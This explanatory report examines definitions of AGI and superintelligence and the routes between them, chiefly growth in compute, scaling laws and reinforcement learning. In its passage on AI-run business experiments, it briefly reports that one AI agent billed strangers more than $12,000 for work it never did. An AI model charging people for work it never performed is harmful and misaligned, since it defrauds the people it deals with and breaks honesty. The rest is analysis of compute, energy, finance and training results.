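# From AGI to superintelligence: compute, algorithms, synthetic data, simulation and real-world feedback as routes

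## What human-level AI and organisation-level superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the general mental ability of a person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that goes far beyond that. Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*), and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Much of the debate since then has been about whether and when anyone would build AGI. Another question is how a system about as capable as one person could come to outperform a whole company or research field of experts at nearly everything.

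### Where the two lines fall

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June and revised in November, gives loose but usable definitions of AGI and superintelligence. It defines AGI as a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. This corresponds to "competent" on DeepMind's older Levels of AGI scale. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), that scale separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers, and its levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman.

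Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure progress towards AGI. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They would give an AI system the same tasks, under the same conditions, as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They think a system that scored above the sample's median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings. This is a harder test than matching an ordinary person, because people's abilities are uneven too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them (ten halves multiplied together). The faculties are related, so the true share is larger, but such people are still unusual.

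The bar for ASI is far higher, and higher than in some other uses of the term. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) measured superintelligence against the best human brains. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an explainer from If Anyone Builds It, uses "superhuman AI" for AI that surpasses the smartest individuals and keeps "superintelligence" for AI that vastly outstrips human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues measure ASI against organisations. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert work against one calendar year. The human side may also recruit from the entire population, and if one brilliant individual would do better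 than any team, the ASI must beat that individual's result.

The definition fixes the humans' technology at 2010 because people can do more with better tools and textbooks, so the standard would otherwise keep changing. At the extreme, a group of people could pass any test for ASI by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. The 2010 limit rules this out, though another fixed year would have worked as well. As a rough check, the world started with 2010 technology, worked on AI for ten years, and had nothing close to an ASI by 2020.

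Genewein and colleagues also considered a rival definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI once it performs virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of people. They reject it partly because it could set a much higher threshold: people who use AI well might still add something long after the AI alone had overtaken every organisation of 2010. They also think it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could contribute no useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. This second objection is mostly about the name. The first is stronger, because it is very hard to forecast when AI will reach a threshold that rises as people get better at using it.

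Neither line is sharp. Behind both stands a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the people who wrote *From AGI to ASI*, published in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all tasks μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the task. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, but it is useful for treating intelligence as a continuum, with ASI well above AGI and a theoretical optimum, the agent AIXI, at the top. If the gap between AGI and ASI is wide enough, the exact thresholds matter less.

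### Faster, more numerous or better

An AI system could outperform an organisation in more than one way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and gets stronger with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things no other animal can.

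Existing organisations surpass individuals mainly by having more people. A company can design every part of a smartphone, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out, but no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. Ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did.

Speeding up one mind has an advantage over adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person working at ten times normal speed, who can look up a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one. A fast mind can also do the parts of a divided job one after another, without losing time to meetings. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and habits of thought, though a single fast system could try different approaches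 in turn.

ASI is defined by results, so the definition leaves open which of these advantages a system uses. Speed and numbers would be enough if every hard problem broke into pieces that a competent person could handle. Any problem that doesn't break up this way requires better thinking, which running more copies won't provide. Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. That may well be right, but it depends on the fast or numerous system succeeding at the research that produces a better system, and that needs separate evidence.

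### How present systems work

In current AI, a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training. They usually begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts a large body of mostly human-made text piece by piece, and the training program adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

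All of this takes calculation, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Pretraining used to take most of the compute, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, often RL on artificial tasks, have started to use as much as pretraining or more.

After training, the numbers inside the model normally stay fixed. A system can still do better on a particular problem if it uses more compute to reason at greater length, or to make many attempts and keep the best. Compute used this way is called test-time compute. Much recent work also turns models into agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

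Both RL and repeated attempts depend on a verifier, which is any procedure for telling good results from bad ones. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, and a suite of tests can check software, but no procedure can check a business plan as quickly.

### Four hard cases

ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures at a superhuman level and that its creators won a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold would almost certainly outperform tens of thousands of biologists with 2010 equipment at this task. But it does only this task, so it is neither an ASI nor an AGI, and Genewein and colleagues exclude it by name.

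A million copies of an average office worker would have the opposite profile, counting as AGI but not ASI. Each copy is an AGI by definition, and together they could get through a huge amount of paperwork. But the test for ASI compares them with experts, and with the best individual where one person would do better than a team, and they would probably lose on problems like general relativity.

Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about a related case. They write that if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster, it would be hard to deny that this was the step to ASI. This case differs partly because of speed and partly because a real AGI would not much resemble an average clerk. Today's models are already superhuman at many tasks, so by the time their weakest abilities reach the human median, their strongest will be far above it. It is still unclear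 whether this is enough for problems that depend on one exceptional idea.

A system at expert level in every field, but above it in none, would have a breadth that no human has. Genewein and colleagues call it arguably a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI. Where it falls depends on how many instances one counts, because they allow a single ASI to consist of millions. One instance would be less capable than a whole research field. Fifty thousand would amount to a research field in which every member also knew all the other fields, and at ten times human speed they might well qualify as ASI wherever expert effort limits progress. Whether a given trained model counts as ASI could therefore depend on how much computing power is available to run it.

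The last case, a system that solves a famous open problem but cannot run a small business, is close to the present situation. Ten days after an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out of work with the company's AI, Claude, the research group Andon Labs had three leading models start companies. (The models in the two cases were not necessarily the same.) According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a browser and email, and no human help. After 77 hours all fifteen had lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One venture on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a same-day service for funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

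The losses prove little, because the companies ran for only three days and no human founders worked under the same rules for comparison. The agents' conduct in an earlier test is more informative. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another sat idle for over 40 hours straight.

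An AI agent can do some parts of a job well and others badly. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent secured permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then failed to order bread in time on some days, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee suspected that old orders had dropped out of the text the model could take into account at once, leaving it with no record of them.

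A system with gaps like these is not an ASI, because the definition of ASI covers virtually all tasks. It could still be an AGI, because that definition covers only most tasks, and many people of median ability could not run a profitable café either.

### Measuring unevenness

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task, they calculate how many human standard deviations the model's score is above or below the human average, and cap the result, for instance at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a system equally far above people at everything scores zero.

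The worked example has two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on competition mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and both models are now old. The cap also makes the index more useful for AGI than for ASI, because three standard deviations above the average is roughly the level of the best person in a thousand, far below that of a whole research field.

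*The Shape of AI* argues that a few weak abilities can keep an AI system from automating a whole task, even when its average ability is very high.

### Where AI stands, and the routes from here

In December 2026, the strongest AI systems outperform human experts in some fields where a verifier can check their answers, but their performance elsewhere is uneven. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. On software tasks with checkable answers, the evaluator METR finds that public models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. Genewein and colleagues do not count current models as AGI because they are not general enough. They report fairly broad agreement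 that the standard approach lacks some elements, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

The proposed routes from AGI to ASI are these:

- more compute, to train larger models or let them work for longer
- many copies, which divide up work as an agent collective
- better algorithms, including entirely new kinds of model
- AI that does AI research, so that each generation helps to build the next (recursive improvement)
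- synthetic data, which models or programs produce for training
- simulation, in which systems practise in modelled worlds
- tools and real-world feedback, such as the results of laboratory experiments

Genewein and colleagues treat compute, algorithms, collectives and recursive improvement as separate pathways. Systems could learn from synthetic data, simulation and real-world feedback once high-quality human text runs out, which will happen later this decade according to an estimate the paper cites. Developers can pursue all these routes at once, and progress on one may speed up another. For each route, the question is what would have to be true for it to take AI from AGI to ASI.

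## Effective compute: how fast the supply grows and what could stop it

More compute is the only route with a long numerical record, so researchers can extrapolate its growth. Genewein and colleagues think that millions of fast human-level systems would plausibly amount to an ASI. They suspect that the main question about this route is how long the supply of compute can keep growing. Chips, energy and investment would all have to grow by many orders of magnitude.

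### What the word "compute" refers to

Physical compute is the number of operations that chips carry out. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the operations, effective compute triples without any new chips.

One measure of physical compute is the world's stock of AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

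Another measure is the largest single training run, which uses a small part of that stock for some months. Epoch AI reports that the largest known run produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. All the chips sold by the end of 2025, working together at peak speed, could have done it in about seven hours. The real record is probably higher by now, because the leading labs disclose little about their training runs. Since even the largest known run needed so little of the stock's capacity, the largest run can for a while grow much faster than the stock, as labs use a bigger share of the chips or use them for longer.

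### The tenfold estimate

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three factors:

- hardware: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, a trend that goes back six decades
- spending: investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade
- algorithms: each year, reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third of the compute it took the year before, a gain of 3 times

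The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For every AI instance that can run today, more instances could then run than there are people.

Small errors grow very large over ten years. Without the rounding, the total would be about 32 billion. If the true value of each factor is a third lower, effective compute grows 3.3 times a year and the ten-year total is only about 170,000. If each is a third higher, growth is nearly 27 times a year and the total is about 180 trillion, a billion times more than in the low case. Cutting the hardware factor by a third would be drastic, since chips would have to stop improving. But an error that size is quite possible for algorithms, because the estimates in the DeepMind report run from 3 to 6 times a year and some of the gain may depend on the scale of training.

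### A billion-dollar job for under $1,000

A second calculation in the report assumes no growth in spending. Better chips and algorithms together make a fixed piece of AI work 4.5 times cheaper each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten. If costs only halved each year, the same job would still fall to about $1 million after ten years.

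Prices have fallen faster than this. The studies they cite found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023, partly because suppliers were competing. Prices can also rise temporarily. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% so far that year because supply was tight.

Genewein and colleagues call the likely result "cognitive industrialization". Whatever mental work AI can do would become a commodity, sold cheaply by interchangeable suppliers, much as happened with manufactured goods. This requires no new frontier ability, because the calculation changes only the price of a fixed workload. In their scenario, almost anyone could spend a few dollars to launch a run like the one that produced the forced Navier–Stokes proof.

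That would change a great deal, but it would not be ASI. If no AI can do a task at any price, cheap compute will not get it done, and people might become the bottleneck on the remaining work. In contests such as cyber-defence, both attackers and defenders would have the cheap systems, so both would still want the newest ones.

Users also tend to run more demanding tasks as AI becomes more energy-efficient. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

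### What the 2026 measurements change

Hardware is still improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

The spending factor looks too high. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, but that figure includes improvement in the chips. Dividing by 1.49 to remove that improvement leaves spending growth of about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI found about the same rate in the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, whose capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) has grown about 70% a year since early 2023. Growth was somewhat faster in the latest quarter, when capital expenditure at the first four of those companies was over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow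 the CAPEX*).

With algorithms still improving threefold a year, the effective compute of newly sold chips is growing about 7.5 times a year. Over ten years that compounds to a 560-million-fold increase, roughly an eighteenth of the report's figure. Growth in new capacity had already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

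Compute for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, much faster than the supply of chips, and that can't continue forever. Part of the growth comes from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and will reach nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than that probably aren't worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

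Labs have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of the supply, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the supply does.

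Training runs can still grow a lot before then. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Training there for nine months at 40% of peak speed would take about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly thirty times as much as Grok 4 took. Meta expects to have a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

The table shows how much depends on which growth rate one extends. All four rows assume that algorithms improve 3 times a year.

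| Growth in physical compute per year | Growth in effective compute per year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75×, the inputs of Genewein and colleagues | 10× (rounded) | 100,000× | 10 billion× |
| 2.5×, AI chips sold since 2024 | 7.5× | 24,000× | 560 million× |
| 5×, largest training runs since 2020 | 15× | 760,000× | 580 billion× |
| 1.5×, better chips with flat spending | 4.5× | 1,800× | 3.4 million× |

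### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA. In the agency's central projection, they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the total, and consumption by AI-focused centres will triple over the same period.

The IEA's projected tripling of AI's electricity use by 2030 is slow compared with the growth in chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, while its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power doubles every ten. These rates imply that compute per watt improves about 1.4 times a year, or nearly sixfold in five years. Three times the electricity at six times the efficiency gives about 18 times the compute by 2030, or growth of 1.8 times a year. If compute kept growing at the current 2.5 times a year, it would increase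 almost 100 times over the same period. So either AI will use far more electricity than the IEA expects, or the growth in compute will slow well before 2030. This estimate is rough because the newest sites are probably more efficient than most. The IEA also sees its projection as a likely path, with a possible upside after 2030.

The current shortages are mostly of equipment and grid connections. Some American developers are therefore planning their own gas-fired power stations, and satellite tracking shows that land clearing or construction has begun on about a fifth of these projects. To supply power reliably, such a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre draws, and gas turbines are in short supply after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,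 Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needs of all the world's AI chips last January at just over 10 gigawatts. On-site gas could therefore matter a lot if developers can get the turbines.

### Chips, memory and the links between them

The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Late deliveries already limit what companies can spend. Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because capacity from outside suppliers was delayed. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

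Production can still rise very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, equal to a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

A chip can also sit idle while it waits for data. When a model generates text, the hardware must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, and in training, thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data could eventually take longer than calculating, so that each added chip contributes less. According to a Stanford course page, memory bandwidth is growing 28% a year and the links between chips 35%, both slower than chip production at 45%.

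The latest measurement, however, suggests that data movement is not becoming a tighter limit, at least for running models. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times. Its index of capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, so it should have grown more slowly than raw compute if data movement were the tightening limit. The index does not cover training one model across several distant sites, which puts more strain on the links.

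### Money

Physical shortages mostly cause delay. Spending growth of 2.5 times a year would run into the size of the world economy.

Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it stood at 1% at the end of 2026 and then grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach 10% of today's world output by mid-2029, 25% by mid-2030 and 100% by the end of 2031. If the world economy grew 3% a year, spending would take about two months longer to equal world output. If spending instead grew 1.7-fold each year, as in recent accounts, it would reach 10% of today's output in spring 2031 and 100% in 2035.

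Ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply spending by about 9,500, to around 95 times current annual world output. The report's own inputs therefore can't produce the factor of 10 billion in an economy anywhere near today's size. AI would have to vastly enlarge the economy first, or algorithms would have to improve much faster than threefold a year.

The companies' own cash sets a nearer limit. Epoch AI found that the five largest spenders' capital expenditure was growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, and projected that capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more in that quarter than their operations brought in. Over twelve months, the free cash flow (what is left after investment) of those three and Microsoft fell 70%, to $62 billion. Alphabet has also committed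 to $924 billion of future purchases. Its shares fell almost 13% in a day after it reported these results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

The five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so much of the further growth now depends on lenders and shareholders. Industry observers disagree about how willing they will be to fund it. The Information, a technology news outlet, describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that meeting demand by 2030 would take nearly $7 trillion.

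Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme while its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, and investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. Broadcom or Google backs most of that debt and would cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors lent $4.5 billion without such backing, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest backed portion. This is good evidence that money was available in 2026, but weaker evidence that it would be available in a downturn, because the guarantors profit from the same boom and Google's parent company is among the companies now spending more cash than they take in.

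### Whether revenue can keep up

The argument that AI will pay for its own growth is based on how fast sales have risen. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Both companies sell nearly everything they can supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes the company's cloud business can grow more than 40% in each of the next two years. The five big spenders also remain profitable, since they spread the cost of a data centre over its working life in their accounts. If revenue keeps growing faster than spending, lenders have little reason to stop lending.

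However, those two revenue figures add up to about $72 billion, against spending of nearly $1 trillion a year. The comparison is slightly unfair, because much of the new capacity serves other customers and will last for years, but the gap is still very wide. Falling costs make it harder to close. If competition forces providers to pass on a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of a task, customers have to buy four times as much work each year just to keep revenue level. So far, their purchases have grown much faster than that. It is unclear whether there is enough useful work for this growth to continue through a few years of cognitive industrialization.

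Financial analysts expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies to plateau. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it reaching $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Forecasts like this have been poor lately, though. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

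Compute would keep growing even in a plateau, because companies would still add chips each year and the chips would keep improving. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate as before, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about eighteen months instead of twelve.

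## Whether more compute makes a single system more capable

Fast growth in compute leads to ASI only if the extra compute turns into ability. Developers can spend it on running more instances, but they can also use it to make one system better at hard problems. The argument that this could go all the way to ASI has four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows.
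2. Lower prediction error brings broad ability.
3. RL and test-time compute extend the gain.
4. Nothing that an ASI needs is beyond what compute can buy.

The evidence is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the last.

### The scaling law

A model's loss in pretraining measures how far off its predictions of the text are on average. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how the loss depends on a model's size and on the amount of training text. They fitted this law:

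L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A, B and the exponents a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. The larger an exponent, the faster its term shrinks as N or D grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the reducible error, and only they shrink with more compute.

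The published exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. Training compute grows in proportion to size times data, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it is best to increase both in equal proportion. Ten times the compute therefore means about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. The size term falls by 32% and the data term by 28%, so the reducible error falls by about 30%. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. Ten such increases would leave about 3%, though high-quality human text would run out long before that.

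Hoffmann and colleagues tested the law by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, as the law predicted.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) has since corrected these numbers, using 240 data points recovered from the positions and colours of dots on a chart in the original paper. It found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The refit gives exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 34%. The published range for the best balance between size and data was also far too narrow, since justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic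 Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms that the range should be more than forty times wider, but the advice to increase size and data equally still stands.

The form of the scaling law matters more for long extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues add the size and data terms, which assumes that more data helps a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta found in *Skaling* (2026) that this assumption fails when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power, which lets size and data interact. On their own training runs, this cut the average error in predictions for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second set of runs, it barely improved predictions for the largest models. The biggest runs in the first set used about 10^22 FLOP, and Grok 4 used some 50,000 times as much. Nobody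 has published a test of either formula at that scale, and Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

### From lower error to ability

Under the refitted law, the reducible part was only about 8% of Chinchilla's loss, so using ten times the compute to cut that part by 30% would have lowered the total by less than 3%. How much this matters depends on what a model must learn to remove those last few per cent. Grammar and familiar phrases are enough to guess most tokens, but a model can reliably predict harder ones, such as the last line of a proof or the result of an experiment, only if it can work them out.

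The link between compute and ability is hard to measure, partly because abilities can seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 researchers reported that small models scored close to zero on some tasks, and that scores jumped abruptly in larger models. They called these abilities emergent. If the jumps are real, a smooth scaling law can't be used to predict what the next model will be able to do. Genewein and colleagues cite later analyses which suggest that at least some of the jumps come from the metric used to score the tasks.

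Suppose a problem has ten steps and a test gives credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time will pass about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60%. As the model gradually improves at each step, its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test with partial credit would show steady progress.

The critics are probably right about many of these cases, and their point makes forecasting easier. But the jumps still matter in practice because much of the work an ASI would do is all-or-nothing, like a proof, which fails if one step is wrong. On a task with a hundred steps, a system that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. A small drop in the error rate can determine whether a system can do a job at all.

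Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the link between loss and ability directly. They used chess because a program can check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. The lower a model's loss after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after RL. At the highest RL budget, ranking the models by loss and by puzzles solved gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text.

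This is good evidence that lowering loss makes a model more capable in the subject it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it makes the model more capable in general, since the training and the tests covered the same subject. Pretraining on general text covers almost everything people write about, so a lower average loss usually means progress in many subjects. The average can still fall while some subjects hardly improve, and people write very little about some kinds of work.

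### Where reinforcement learning levels off

RL produces a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on measuring it. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which practised mathematics problems with checkable answers. They then tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. With the symbols renamed to avoid a clash with the scaling law, their formula is:

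R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R(C) is the share of problems that the model solves after an amount C of RL compute. R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. The S-shaped curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

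Scores can't exceed 100%, so they must eventually level off, but the ceilings were much lower than that. The best recipe in one comparison had a ceiling of 61%, and some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings.

A better base model or training method can raise the ceiling, however. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A flat curve therefore means that extra RL compute has stopped improving one model trained with one recipe.

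Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning to train models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage grew much more slowly above 32 billion parameters. Training on mathematics raised scores in programming and science only slightly, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

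Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the effects of reinforcement learning outside mathematics are hard to predict. They trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. They also fitted curves to part of each training run and used them to forecast performance at nearly double the compute. The forecasts were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning. One run kept improving linearly with the logarithm of compute, while another, which had added programming problems, began to level off. Since forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable even when compute nearly doubled, such forecasts are not enough to establish what a millionfold increase would do.

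ASI must be capable at virtually all tasks, so this is a serious gap in the argument. Developers can respond by running RL on many more kinds of task, but this is expensive and requires a verifier for each kind.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. One view, which *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes as prominent, is that the model can already produce correct solutions after pretraining, but rarely, and RL makes them common. The main evidence is that a model usually does better on its first try after RL, but the original model often catches up if it gets enough tries.

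Cheng and colleagues found that, in most of their mathematics tests, models did better on the first attempt after RL but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task at which one of the original models seldom succeeded, RL raised that model's first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Across several tests, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new, since 16 attempts is a small sample.

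In the chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also promoted correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it strengthened some wrong moves too. The models still struggled to find lines of play longer than five moves.

Making a rare success common can, in practice, amount to a new ability. A system that finds a proof once in a million attempts needs a vast amount of compute and a way to recognise the right answer, while one that finds it every second time can do useful mathematics. RL could also build on its own gains if steps that were once rare become routine and the model can then combine them. But if the original model has practically no chance of producing a solution, RL has nothing to reward. What RL can achieve therefore depends on pretraining, and the best split of compute between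 the two changes with scale. For the smallest chess model that Shen and colleagues studied in detail, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

### What RL and longer thinking cost

The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) estimates how much compute these gains require, using OpenAI's charts for o1, the company's first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute.

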